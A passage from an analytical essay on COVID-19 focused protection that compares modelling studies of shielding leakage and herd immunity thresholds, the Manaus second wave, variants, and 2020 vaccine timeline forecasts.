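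Without shielding, the epidemic killed 415 people per 100,000. Perfect shielding lowered this to 88, nearly all of them lower-risk people. When shielding was 80 percent effective, 222 died. The 20 percent leakage therefore raised deaths by about 150 percent compared with perfect shielding, though the partial shielding still prevented nearly half of the deaths that occurred with none.

The formula gives almost the same numbers. Of every 100,000 residents, 7,000 are at higher risk. If everyone caught the virus, 350 of the higher-risk residents and 93 of the other 93,000 would die. Total deaths are therefore 350 times the attack rate in the protected group, plus 93 times 94 percent.

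| Leakage | Attack rate among higher-risk people | Deaths per 100,000 by the formula | Deaths per 100,000 in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 87 | 88 |
| 5% | 13% | 134 | not reported |
| 10% | 25% | 174 | not reported |
| 20% | 43% | 238 | 222 |
| 100% | 94% | 417 | 415 |

Two features of the simulations explain most of the gap at 20 percent. Shielded people pass on fewer infections, and the estimate falls to about 230 when this is included, as Neufeld and colleagues do. Care home residents also died at about a third of the rate of higher-risk people in the community, which brings the estimate down to about 221.

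The table also shows that even with perfect shielding, an unrestricted epidemic kills 87 lower-risk people per 100,000. If 10 percent of everyone in this city caught the virus instead, about 44 people per 100,000 would die, half as many. Perfect shielding leads to about as many deaths as a uniform epidemic that reaches 20 percent of the population. With 20 percent leakage, the equivalent is a uniform epidemic that reaches 54 percent.

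### Why caution among low-risk people raised deaths

Smith and colleagues doubted that lower-risk people would keep living normally during a large epidemic. Apple's records of requests for directions suggest that movement in England fell by as much as 70 percent in the week before the first lockdown. The researchers therefore reran the simulations with lower-risk people halving their contacts while shielding lasted. Deaths per 100,000 rose from 88 to 300 under perfect shielding, and from 222 to 321 when shielding was 80 percent effective.

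It seems odd that fewer contacts should lead to more deaths, but the same kind of arithmetic explains it:

1. Halving contacts lowers R among lower-risk people to about 1.4, since they no longer meet the shielded 7 percent either.
2. The first wave infects about half of them, which leaves 47 percent of the city immune. The herd immunity threshold is 67 percent.
3. New cases fall below the limit, so shielding ends and everyone returns to normal contact at the same time.
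4. With 53 percent of the city still susceptible, R is about 1.6 and a second wave begins.
5. The second wave infects about 63 percent of those who are still susceptible, including higher-risk people, who have neither immunity nor protection.

Even perfect shielding saves very few people if it ends too soon. Over both waves, the calculation gives 298 deaths per 100,000 people with perfect shielding and 320 with 20 percent leakage, both within 1 percent of the simulations. It gives about 327 if everyone had halved their contacts during the first wave and no one had been shielded.

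Care homes did especially badly when the city did not reach herd immunity, because each home was a cluster of people without immunity, and a single infection after shielding ended could start a large outbreak. If shielding leaked but the city did reach herd immunity, care home residents were safer than higher-risk people in the community.

Deaths depend heavily on the order in which the precautions end. If lower-risk people return to normal first and higher-risk people keep shielding until the second wave is over, deaths come to about 70 per 100,000 with perfect shielding and about 190 with 20 percent leakage. Neufeld and colleagues also recommended ending social distancing before the isolation of vulnerable people, because distancing would leave too few people immune. In their example, hospitals can cope only if distancing holds R to about 1.4, which they said would leave 45 percent of the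 population immune when about 60 percent was needed. Their equation gives a figure somewhat lower than 45 percent, which strengthens the point.

That solution makes shielding last longer. Neufeld and colleagues calculated that lowering R from 2.4 to 1.2 delays an epidemic's peak from about day 35 to about day 160. Vulnerable people would have to isolate through that slower wave and then the next one. A government following the Declaration could try to avoid the delay by persuading low-risk people to live normally from the start, but many of them might refuse while hospitals were filling up.

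### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Much of the worst result comes from the rule that shielding never restarts. Smith and colleagues took the limit of 60 cases from the British figure on 1 April 2021, when official shielding advice ended. Britain had begun vaccinating by then, but the simulated city has no vaccine. If cases rose again, a real health department would probably tell vulnerable people to resume shielding, and many would do so without being told. The figure of 300 deaths is therefore better evidence about the danger of ending protection early than about focused protection in general.

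Smith and colleagues compared different amounts of shielding with one another and with no shielding. They did not simulate suppression lasting until a vaccine arrived, so their simulations cannot show that suppression would have saved more lives. The comparison with a 10 percent attack rate partly addresses this, but it assumes that suppression succeeds and leaves out the harms of suppression.

Most of the other assumptions favor shielding. Smith and colleagues used fatality rates toward the low end of published estimates and kept them fixed even when hospitals were full. At the simulated peak, patients needed about 18 times the available intensive care beds without shielding and roughly ten times with it, so many patients who could have survived with treatment would have died. The main simulations also assume lifelong immunity and no new variants, both of which help a strategy that relies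 on infection. They do not count lasting illness.

The model also makes a favorable assumption about how neatly people can be separated by risk. The 7 percent at higher risk account for 79 percent of the deaths that would follow if everyone caught the virus. In *Segmentation and shielding of the most vulnerable members of the population*, van Bunnik, Morgan and colleagues (2021) estimated for a separate British model that the most vulnerable 8 percent accounted for only half of severe disease, and the most vulnerable 20 percent for 80 percent. Severe disease and death are different measures, but the gap suggests that shielding 7 percent of a real city would leave more deaths among the others than Smith and colleagues counted.

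A few of the model's assumptions make shielding look worse. The model assumes that people in the community mix at random, which makes the unrestricted epidemic larger than it would be if some people had many contacts and others few. It also assumes that the virus spreads very fast, with cases doubling about every three days, which raises peak hospital demand. Smith and colleagues repeated the simulations with R0 at 2.5 and 3.5 and reached the same general conclusions.

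### Models more favorable to targeting

Several other groups modeled special protection for vulnerable people and came to more encouraging conclusions. Most of them kept some restrictions on everyone else.

In April and May 2020, van Bunnik and colleagues looked for a way out of Britain's first lockdown. Their main scenario divides the population into 20 percent who are vulnerable, 20 percent who are their closest contacts ("shielders"), and 60 percent who are neither. It assumes that immunity lasts a year on average. After lockdown, restrictions on the general population ease partly over 12 weeks, while protection of the vulnerable becomes stricter than it was during lockdown. R for the vulnerable falls to 0.4, compared with 1.7 just before lockdown. The ratio of the two gives a rough measure of leakage, 24 percent of the earlier exposure.

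In the year after lockdown, 19 percent of the vulnerable group caught the virus, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. The vulnerable group's share of severe disease fell from 80 to 55 percent. The second wave had a lower peak among vulnerable people than the first. If fewer than 74 percent of them followed the protective measures, the second peak could be higher than the first. That threshold corresponds to leakage of about 43 percent on the same rough measure. The test is lenient, because a second wave only slightly smaller than the first would pass.

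Protecting a smaller group led to more infections both inside and outside that group. When only the most vulnerable 2 percent were shielded, 27 percent of them and 79 percent of everyone else caught the virus, because fewer people were taking precautions. Van Bunnik and colleagues wanted shielders tested frequently, and they considered contact tracing, household quarantine and voluntary distancing necessary for the general population. In all their scenarios, the extra protection continues indefinitely. They warned that the scenarios were too simple to serve as predictions.

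Acemoglu and colleagues use an economic model to find the combination of restrictions that minimizes economic loss for a given number of deaths, or deaths for a given economic loss. The model covers American adults in three age groups, 20 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over, with fatality rates of 0.1, 1 and 6 percent. It sets R0 at 1.9, which already allows for masks and basic hygiene, and assumes that a vaccine and a cure arrive after 546 days. The paper defines "lockdown" as any costly measure that reduces contact. Even a complete lockdown removes only 75 percent of a group's contact, because people still meet in the street or break the rules. Leakage for older people under full lockdown is therefore 25 percent.

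Keeping deaths below 0.1 percent of adults cost 25.9 percent of a year's GDP under the best policy that treated all ages alike. Stricter rules for people aged 65 and over lowered the cost to 17.6 percent. If the government instead limited the loss to 10 percent of GDP, the same kind of targeting reduced deaths from 0.72 to 0.27 percent of adults. Adding better testing and measures to keep the age groups apart lowered the cost of meeting the 0.1 percent target to 4.8 percent of GDP.

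These are large gains, but people under 65 don't return to normal life in either the cheaper or the safer version. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that the optimal policy restricts younger people for a long time because older people still meet them. The effects of restricting the two groups multiply. Full lockdown of older people alone cuts the exposure passing from younger to older people to 25 percent of normal, and adding the strictest lockdown the model allows for younger people cuts it to about 12 percent.

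The death rates also reflect how much restrictions on younger people protect older ones. Dividing the death rate among older people by the fatality rate for those infected suggests that about 5 percent of them catch the virus under the safer targeted policy and about 12 percent under the cheaper one. The cheaper policy is closer to the Declaration because the population reaches herd immunity mainly through infections among people under 65. But older people begin to leave lockdown only after about a year, and younger people spend part of that time under restrictions. In slides about the model, Acemoglu and colleagues cautioned that it was not a literal policy prescription.

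Neufeld and colleagues took a view closer to the Declaration's. They argued that isolating a minority thoroughly would probably work better than distancing for everyone, cost less, and leave a population that could resist further outbreaks. However, they explored different levels of leakage without estimating how low a real program could get it. Their list of measures, including home deliveries, help with communication and separate living space, resembles the plans that Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya published later. They also wanted a mixture of isolation and distancing. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that general distancing was more effective when R was low, and that isolating vulnerable people should take priority when R was high.

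A Japanese model that cites the Declaration assumes that protection has no leaks, so the virus spreads only among an "active" group (Akamatsu, Nagae and colleagues, 2021, *Model-based analysis on social acceptability and feasibility of a focused protection strategy*). Restrictions on that group tighten and loosen so that the number of infected people never exceeds what hospitals can handle. With R0 at 2.5 and everyone under 60 in the active group, Japan would reach herd immunity with at least 130,000 deaths, compared with 1.4 million if nobody were protected.

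Akamatsu and colleagues did not think the Japanese public would accept 130,000 deaths. They judged the strategy viable only if the disease was a tenth as severe as early estimates suggested and R0 was no higher than 2. They hoped that undetected mild infections would lower the severity estimates that far. The later estimates that Smith and colleagues collected do not support such a large reduction. Akamatsu and colleagues described their result as an upper bound on what protection by age could achieve, since real protection would leak.

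Their calculations also show that a government cannot make protection safer just by protecting more people. With R0 at 2.5, 60 percent of the population has to become immune to reach herd immunity. People under 60 make up 65 percent of Japan's population, so more than nine in ten of them would have to catch the virus. People under 50 make up only 52 percent, which is too few even if they all caught it. The protected group would then come out of isolation into a population still below the threshold.

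*Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* describes the same trade-off in a simulation that lifts lockdown in May 2020 for people below a chosen age and keeps it until the end of the year for everyone older. Keeping everyone over 45 in lockdown led to the fewest deaths in 2020 but a large second wave in 2021, because so many of them were still susceptible. An age limit of 65 minimized deaths over the two years. A limit of 60 led to an average of 138,000 deaths by the end of 2021, or roughly 200 per 100,000 people. That is close to Smith and colleagues' figure for leaky shielding, although the two models differ in many ways.

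### Where the models disagree

| Model | Leakage | Rules for everyone else | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 0% or 20% in the main scenarios | None; halved contact in some runs | When weekly cases fall below 60 per 100,000 |
| Van Bunnik and colleagues | About 24% | Partial restrictions, stricter for close contacts | Never |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 25% under full lockdown | Lockdown of varying strictness | At the vaccine, or gradually after about a year |
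| Neufeld and colleagues | Any value from 0 to 100% | A mixture with social distancing recommended | At herd immunity, after distancing ends |
| Akamatsu and colleagues | 0% | Restrictions that adjust to hospital capacity | When the outbreak in the active group ends |

Acemoglu et al. and van Bunnik et al. reached more favorable conclusions than Smith et al. mainly because they kept restrictions on the rest of the population, which left less infection to leak through. Optimism about leakage does not explain most of the disagreement, since both assumed slightly more leakage than Smith et al. did in their imperfect scenario. Only Smith et al. calculated deaths under leaky protection combined with normal life for everyone else, the combination that the Declaration's policy would probably have produced.

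The modelers also judge success by different standards. Acemoglu and colleagues compare targeted restrictions with uniform ones and find that targeting does better because it puts the strictest measures where they prevent the most deaths. Van Bunnik and colleagues ask whether the second wave will be smaller than the first. Smith and colleagues emphasize how much worse leaky shielding does than perfect shielding. A policy could meet the first two standards and still lead to the large increase in deaths that Smith and colleagues describe.

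How protection is assumed to end matters just as much. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a vaccine arrives on day 546, so it makes sense to protect older people until then, even if the population never reaches herd immunity. Without a vaccine, protection has to continue until enough other people are immune, so anything that slows the epidemic among them also prolongs older people's isolation.

When targeting is combined with general restrictions and the aim is still herd immunity, the restrictions are hard to set because they have to be strict enough to protect hospitals but loose enough to let immunity build up. In Akamatsu and colleagues' model, the government does this by holding R at exactly 1 while hospitals are at capacity, which requires it to know how many people are still susceptible and how each rule affects their contacts. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Transmission dynamics reveal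 the impracticality of COVID-19 herd immunity strategies*, simulated this kind of control for the United Kingdom and considered it impractical because it left so little room for error and depended on so many poorly measured quantities. Suppression does not need such fine control, because pushing R further below 1 than necessary means extra restrictions but does not set off a larger epidemic while they last.

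## Herd immunity through infection

Under the Declaration's plan, high-risk people could stop shielding safely only once enough other people were immune. Reaching that point depended on how many infections herd immunity requires and how well one infection protects against the next.

### The threshold and the overshoot

The formula for the herd immunity threshold follows from the definition of R. If a share p of the population is immune, and immune people are spread evenly, the same share of an infected person's R0 transmissions fails:

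R = R0 × (1 − p)

Infections stop growing when R is 1, which happens when p = 1 − 1/R0. But an epidemic that nobody restrains does not stop there. The final-size equation used earlier for leakage gives the share who catch the virus by the end:

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected by the end of an unrestricted epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 89% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 6 | 83% | More than 99% |

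Epidemiologists call the difference overshoot. It arises because an epidemic reaches the threshold at its peak, when the most people are infected. In the standard model with an R0 of 3, about 30 percent of the population is infected at that moment. They each infect slightly less than one other person on average, those people infect fewer still, and another 27 percent of the population catches the virus before the epidemic ends. More than a quarter of all infections therefore come after the threshold. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warned that reaching the threshold does not mean the epidemic is over, and that officials should take great care in explaining this to the public.

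The Declaration, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy, defines herd immunity as "the point at which the rate of new infections is stable". The rate is briefly stable at the peak of a first epidemic, which would be the worst time for a vulnerable person to go out, and it is also stable when a disease infects the same large number of people every year. *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) defines herd immunity more strictly, as a level of immunity at which spread declines and stops even after all precautions end. High-risk people coming out of shielding needed herd immunity in this stricter sense.

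The herd immunity threshold varied by place because R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus. *Bayesian Inference of State-Level COVID-19 Basic Reproduction Numbers across the United States* used reported cases up to June 2020 to estimate R0, with values from 2.3 in Wyoming to 7.1 in New Jersey. The corresponding thresholds are 57 and 86 percent.

### Steering an epidemic to the threshold

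A government could in principle avoid the overshoot by slowing the epidemic just enough that it ends at the threshold. Brett and Rohani examined this for the United Kingdom, using an R0 of 2.3, which gives a threshold of 57 percent. In the simplest model, measures that hold the initial R at about 1.5 until the epidemic burns out would leave about 57 percent of people immune. Measures that hold it at 1.2 would leave only 31 percent immune, and R would rise to about 1.6 when the measures ended.

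Brett and Rohani calculated that R had to fall to about 1.2 to keep the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital near its April 2020 level, an average of 17,800. If the government kept its measures at a fixed strength, reaching herd immunity without running out of hospital beds would require more than 300,000, and the National Health Service had about 125,000 in total. A country that can reduce R from 2.3 to 1.2 needs only a little more effort to get it below 1 and suppress the virus. They concluded that a government able to protect its hospitals might as well aim for suppression.

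Brett and Rohani did find a mathematical solution, similar to the control in Akamatsu and colleagues' model, in which everyone aged 60 and over isolates perfectly and the government holds R at exactly 1 while hospitals are full. They estimated that this would take about 12 months of distancing, or 7 to 11 months on a rougher calculation from antibody surveys. Even then, R could rise above 1 when older people resumed their usual contacts. Preventing that requires some overshoot among younger people, and there is too little with fewer than about 20,000 beds for COVID-19 patients.

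Supporters of focused protection could answer that the epidemic needs less steering if the people most likely to need a hospital bed avoid exposure. The same model partly supports this. It projects about 410,000 deaths with no measures, but about 105,000 if people aged 60 and over greatly reduce their contacts and isolation of people with symptoms prevents a fifth of transmission. Hospital capacity remains a problem, however. When only older people distance themselves, isolation of the sick has to prevent at least 41 percent of transmission to keep the number of hospital patients below 100,000, which would already fill most of the country's beds. If isolation prevents more than 54 percent, it suppresses the epidemic altogether.

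### Why variation between people lowers the threshold

The formula 1 − 1/R0 gives the herd immunity threshold if everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and pass it on. But a bartender with hundreds of contacts a week will probably catch it before a retired person who sees two neighbors, and once immune, the bartender is unlikely to infect those contacts. Infection therefore immunizes the people most likely to spread the virus first, and the epidemic starts to shrink after fewer infections than the formula predicts. Vaccinating people at random does not have this effect.

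Britton and colleagues modeled how differences in age and social activity affect the herd immunity threshold. Their model had six age groups. Half of each group had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half as many, and a quarter had twice as many. The researchers simulated an epidemic under restrictions, lifted the restrictions after it ended, and checked whether a second epidemic could begin. With an R0 of 2.5, 43 percent of the population had to catch the virus to prevent a second epidemic, compared with 60 percent if everyone were alike. Activity mattered more than age, lowering the threshold to 46 percent on its own, while age alone lowered it only to 56 percent.

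Infection rates in the model vary widely by age and activity. At the 43 percent threshold, 72 percent of the most active people aged 20 to 39 have caught the virus, compared with only 15 percent of the least active people aged 60 and over. This supports the case for focused protection, because the people who contribute most to herd immunity are mostly at low risk. Britton and colleagues also expected that special protection for older people would lower the threshold further, because older people have the fewest contacts. However, they chose the activity levels arbitrarily, assumed lasting immunity, and described 43 percent as an illustration, not a best estimate.

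The mathematical epidemiologist Gabriela Gomes and her colleagues thought the effect could be much larger. Montalbán, Corder and Gomes derived a formula for it in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (2020). They measured variation by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. A CV of 0 means that everyone is alike. They assumed that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, which is lopsided. When the CV is large, most people are below average and a few are far above it.

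If everyone were alike and a share S of the population were still susceptible, R would be R0 × S. With variation, the people who remain are also harder to infect than average, and for a gamma distribution this makes R equal to R0 × S^(1+CV²). Setting R to 1 and solving for the share already infected gives:

Threshold = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1+CV²))

With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 1, the exponent is one half. The square root of one third is 0.58, so the threshold is 42 percent. The 58 percent who have escaped infection are, on average, 58 percent as susceptible as the original population. Transmission therefore falls to 0.58 × 0.58, or one third, of its original level, which brings R down from 3 to 1.

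If people differ in their number of contacts instead, the exponent becomes 1/(1+2CV²). The effect is stronger because people with many contacts are both more likely to catch the virus and more likely to pass it on. For an R0 of 3, the formulas give these thresholds:

| CV | Threshold if susceptibility varies | Threshold if contacts vary | Infected in an unrestricted epidemic if susceptibility varies |
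|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 52% | 86% |
| 1 | 42% | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 33% |

The last column, from the same model, shows that variation reduces overshoot but does not eliminate it. With a CV of 1, herd immunity is reached at 42 percent, but an unrestricted epidemic still infects two thirds of the population.

The two groups' mathematics agree closely. *The risk for a new COVID-19 wave* (2020) uses the same three levels of activity as Britton and colleagues and gives their CV as 0.48. With that CV, the formula for varying contacts gives a threshold of 47 percent for an R0 of 2.5 and 53 percent for an R0 of 3, compared with Britton and colleagues' own results of 46.3 and 52.5 percent for activity alone. *The risk for a new COVID-19 wave* also reports that Gomes and her colleagues considered CVs between 2 and 4. With an R0 of 3, those values give thresholds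 of 20 percent or less. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a paper critical of lockdowns, cited model estimates of 10 to 20 and 10 to 25 percent to support its case. The amount of variation between people therefore determined whether a country needed to infect half of its population or a tenth of it.

Nobody could measure well how much susceptibility varied between people. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect of this variation almost impossible to quantify. They show that in a model it is equivalent to some fraction of the population being immune from the start. The variation was also hard to infer from the shape of an epidemic. A wave may peak early because few highly susceptible people remain, or because people have become more careful. Both produce the same curve,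 but in the second case the epidemic returns when people relax.

The number of contacts each person has also changes over time. A student who meets many people in September may study alone in November, while someone else starts a job in a shop. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) therefore argued that an epidemic can stop growing well below the standard threshold without reaching herd immunity. The people who were most active during the first wave are immune, but as others take their place, the virus spreads through them. On this account, Gomes and her colleagues' mechanism was real but its protection was temporary.

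### Testing the early forecasts

Gupta's forecast that the virus would take about three months to spread through the population implied herd immunity by around the turn of 2021. Her group had argued in September 2020 that existing immunity might make the threshold lower than expected. Her forecast assumed that low-risk people would return to normal life, and they did not, so the absence of herd immunity in January does not refute it. An unrestricted epidemic with an R0 of 3 might well have passed its peak in three months, because so many people would have been ill at once. In Brett and Rohani's work, keeping the number of ill people within hospital capacity required a year of distancing.

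The claim that thresholds were as low as 10 to 20 percent did not depend on people living normally, and it fits the American evidence badly. Trust for America's Health's *20 Public Health Organizations Condemn Herd Immunity Scheme*, a joint statement against the Declaration, put the share of Americans still at risk at 85 to 90 percent, which implies that 10 to 15 percent had been infected. Park (2025), in *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience*, cites modeling estimates that the share with immunity from infection reached 25 percent by 1 January 2021 and 38 percent by 15 February. If herd immunity had begun at 20 percent, infections should have been dwindling by then, especially with many people still taking precautions. Regions that the first wave missed could have supplied many of the new infections, since a country is not one well-mixed population. But some places had far more infections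 than the low estimates allow. The highest of the 2020 surveys that Park lists, in South Africa and in Queens, New York, found antibodies in 68 percent of people. With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 2, even an unrestricted epidemic would stop at 33 percent. Some of these surveys sampled high-risk areas, so they are better evidence of how large a local epidemic can become than of infection levels in whole countries.

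Sweden's health authority had earlier made a similarly optimistic prediction that proved wrong. According to *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread*, it predicted in April 2020 that the country would approach herd immunity in May.

### What happens when immunity is partial or temporary

All of the thresholds so far assume that infection gives complete and permanent protection against reinfection. Alwan and colleagues doubted this, writing in the Memorandum that there was "no evidence for lasting protective immunity" and predicting recurrent epidemics.

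If infection gives only partial protection, a larger share of people must have been infected to reach herd immunity. Britton and colleagues' formula for an imperfect vaccine, which also applies to infection, divides the ordinary threshold by the reduction in risk. With an R0 of 3 and immunity that prevents 80 percent of reinfections, the threshold rises from 67 to 83 percent. If immunity prevents only half of reinfections, the formula gives 133 percent, so herd immunity is impossible even if everyone has had the virus.

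Montalbán and colleagues find the same limit in their model of reinfection. The outcome depends on the ratio of a recovered person's risk of infection to that of someone who has never had the virus. If this ratio is below 1/R0, the disease eventually dies out and some people never catch it. Above 1/R0, the disease persists and everyone eventually catches it repeatedly. Variation between people does not change this limit, so even a very low herd immunity threshold for the first wave would not have prevented repeated infection.

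Immunity that starts out complete but fades leads to a similar result. In one set of simulations, Smith and colleagues assumed that immunity lasts 240 days on average, which they took from the World Health Organization as an upper limit for immunity after infection. If R0 is 3 and nobody takes precautions, infections in the standard model with fading immunity eventually settle at a level where one third of the population is susceptible at any time and the average person catches the virus about once a year. A high-risk person who came out of shielding at that point, having never been infected, would catch it after about four months on average. If immunity lasted ten years instead, the average wait would be about five years.

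In both cases the rate of new infections is stable, which meets the Declaration's definition of herd immunity, so the definition is not enough to tell whether a vulnerable person can safely go out. Shielding until the first epidemic ended would gain an 80-year-old a substantial part of their remaining life at lower risk if immunity lasted ten years, but only a few months if it lasted 240 days.

Early research could not establish how long immunity lasted. Milne, Hames and colleagues, in *Does infection with or vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 lead to lasting immunity?*, found that the duration of the immune response varied with age and severity of illness. This variation mattered for focused protection, which relied on immunity in mostly young people with mostly mild infections.

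### Manaus and the variants

Manaus, a large city in the Brazilian Amazon, became the best-known real-world test of herd immunity through infection. The virus spread there largely unchecked in the spring of 2020, and then infections fell. Buss and colleagues tested stored samples from blood donors and estimated that, by October, the share of people who had been infected exceeded the standard herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 3. In January 2021, a second wave overwhelmed the city's hospitals.

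Sabino and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, considered several explanations, which could overlap. The estimate of past infections might have been too high, immunity from the first wave might have faded, or a new variant, later named Gamma, might have spread more easily or escaped existing immunity. The first possibility led to a long dispute. Blood donors are not a random sample of a city, and because antibodies fade, Buss and colleagues had adjusted the measured share upward to count people who no longer tested positive. If only half of the city had been infected, an R0 of 3 would have meant an effective reproduction number of 1.5, enough for a second wave even without any loss of immunity.

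Manaus alone therefore cannot show how quickly immunity failed, but it is still strong evidence against relying on herd immunity to decide when vulnerable people can stop isolating. A severe first wave, a long decline in cases and a high antibody estimate all wrongly suggested that the danger had passed. Supporters of the Declaration can fairly say that Manaus did not practice focused protection, so its death toll does not measure what their plan would have done. But the plan needed the same kind of immunity to protect vulnerable people once they stopped isolating.

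New variants made herd immunity harder to reach. Alpha, which spread widely in the winter of 2020 to 2021, was more contagious than the original virus, and Delta was more contagious still. *Emulation of epidemics via Bluetooth-based virtual safe virus spread* cites an R0 of 5.1 for Delta, which gives a threshold of about 80 percent. A population that had just reached the original threshold of 67 percent would have faced an R of 1.7 when Delta arrived, even if nobody's immunity had faded. Past infection would have had to prevent at least 80 percent of reinfections to keep Delta from circulating permanently.

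Omicron, which appeared in late 2021, was much better at infecting people who already had immunity. This undermined herd immunity more than a higher R0 alone would have. A higher R0 raises the threshold, which a population can still reach if immunity blocks infection well, but no number of past infections is enough if immunity blocks it poorly. The Declaration did not discuss such variants. The Memorandum correctly predicted recurrent epidemics, but it attributed them to waning immunity and did not mention new variants either.

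### Protection against infection and against severe disease

Immunity that fails to prevent an infection can still keep the infected person out of hospital. Antibodies in the nose and throat help prevent infection but decline within months. Other parts of the immune system respond more slowly but last longer, and they can limit an infection after it has begun.

In a pooled analysis published in *The Lancet* in 2023, Stein and colleagues distinguished protection against reinfection from protection against severe disease. Past infection protected well against reinfection with the variants before Omicron, though less so over time. Protection against reinfection with Omicron was much weaker and faded faster. Protection against severe disease remained high for all the variants they examined, including the first form of Omicron. One weakness of these comparisons is that people who survived a first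 infection may have been hardier than those not yet infected. The comparisons also cover only months, so they cannot establish that the protection is lifelong.

The finding supports part of what the Declaration's defenders argued. *the beauty of vaccines and natural immunity* called the Memorandum's sentence about lasting immunity false. The article was written after Walensky, who had signed the Memorandum, became director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It argued that immunity against severe disease and death was well established and probably permanent, but conceded that infection might not permanently protect against reinfection. "Probably permanent" went beyond the evidence, but on severe disease the article was closer to the later results than the Memorandum was. Alwan and colleagues had written of "protective immunity" without saying what it protected against, so a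 reader could easily have concluded that recovery gave no durable benefit.

Focused protection was supposed to keep vulnerable people uninfected until other people's immunity made it safe for them to go out. But the immunity that lasted was protection against severe disease, which directly benefits only the person who has it. A 25-year-old who recovers is less likely to become seriously ill next time, but that does not protect a grandmother who has avoided the virus unless it also makes the 25-year-old less likely to infect her. She could get lasting protection only by catching the virus herself or, once one was available, from a vaccine.

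Temporary protection against infection in people who had recently recovered still slowed the spread and helped waves peak and decline. A high-risk person could have used the months after a wave for a postponed operation or a family visit, but the next wave or variant would probably have meant shielding again.

Park views infection more favorably, proposing that governments should have kept the virus at low but non-zero levels so that people acquired immunity from small exposures at little risk. His main evidence is that countries with fewer COVID-19 deaths per month also had more infections per death, about 1,470 in East Asia and New Zealand compared with about 180 in hard-hit Western countries. However, he uses deaths both to estimate exposure and to calculate infections per death. Any country with unusually few deaths will therefore appear to have both low exposure and mild infections,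 even if the amount of virus people inhaled made no difference. Park acknowledges that the data are limited and that some of the surveys came too early to be representative. Even if he were right, his policy would require controlling exposure across the whole population, which is much closer to suppression than to letting low-risk people live normally.

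## How long each strategy had to last, and what would end it

If infection could not make it safe for vulnerable people to stop shielding permanently, they would have to wait for a vaccine. Alwan and colleagues expected one within months. According to the Declaration's website, herd immunity would take three to six months, which from October 2020 meant January to April 2021. Vaccines reached most older people in England and the United States in those same months, so the two strategies turned out to need about the same amount of time. But focused protection required most low-risk people to catch the virus by spring, while suppression meant keeping infections as low as possible until then.

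### What people could expect in October 2020

Several vaccines were in their final trials, and their makers had published schedules. *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla*, published on 16 October, listed three requirements for emergency authorization in the United States. Pfizer had to show that the vaccine worked, which meant waiting until enough people in the trial had fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group. It had to follow half of the participants for two months after their last dose to check for side effects. It also had to prove that it could manufacture the vaccine consistently. Bourla thought the first result might come by the end of October and expected to reach the safety milestone in the third week of November. Moderna could apply for authorization on 25 November at the earliest, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

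Officials gave similar dates. CNN's *Fauci says findings on a potential coronavirus vaccine are expected* (2020) reported that Fauci expected findings by early December but thought vaccination might not noticeably slow the epidemic until the second or third quarter of 2021. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, reportedly told members of parliament that the Oxford vaccine could be ready just after Christmas. Chatham House's *A Dose of Realism on a COVID-19 Vaccine Strategy* (2020) repeated this but cautioned that a targeted vaccination program would not bring back normal life.

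Companies and governments had reasons to sound optimistic, so independent vaccine forecasts are a better guide. Kane, Moyer and colleagues describe a survey of 28 vaccine experts in early summer 2020 (*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, 2022). McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu combined monthly predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records (*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*). McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about each type of vaccine and used their answers to simulate thousands of possible futures (*COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, 2020). The British website UnHerd reported the odds given by "superforecasters", a company's name for its most accurate forecasters. *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020) came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users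 had also answered vaccine questions in October.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues | June to July 2020 | Vaccine available to people at highest risk in the US or Canada | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues | June to July 2020 | Vaccine available to the general public there | September or October 2021 | Spring 2021 |
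| McAndrew and colleagues | September 2020 | Emergency approval in the US | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| Superforecasters | September 2020 | Large-scale US distribution by April 2021 | 70% | Happened |
| McDonnell and colleagues | October 2020 | Full or conditional approval by a strict regulator | Under 2% in 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 | December 2020, in the European Union |
| Metaculus users | Late October 2020 | 10 million people given a vaccine more than 75% effective by 1 March 2021 | 27% | Happened by 30 January |

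All of these forecasts were too cautious, but most predicted protection for high-risk people in the first half of 2021. The experts Kane and colleagues surveyed expected the general public to wait about six months longer than people at high risk. The earlier date mattered more for deaths because risk was so concentrated among older people that vaccinating them first could prevent most deaths long before everyone had a dose. The age gradient central to the Declaration's argument therefore also shortened the time suppression had to last.

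Vaccines could still be long delayed or fail. McDonnell and colleagues estimated less than a 1 percent chance that every existing candidate would fail, but the figure rose to almost 20 percent when they used more pessimistic answers from their experts. Those experts also doubted that the first vaccines would end the pandemic by themselves. The New Daily (2020) reported that Kate Bingham, who chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, had warned in *The Lancet* that a vaccine might never arrive, or might only reduce symptoms. In August, McAndrew and colleagues' forecasters expected an emergency vaccine to be only about 50 percent effective.

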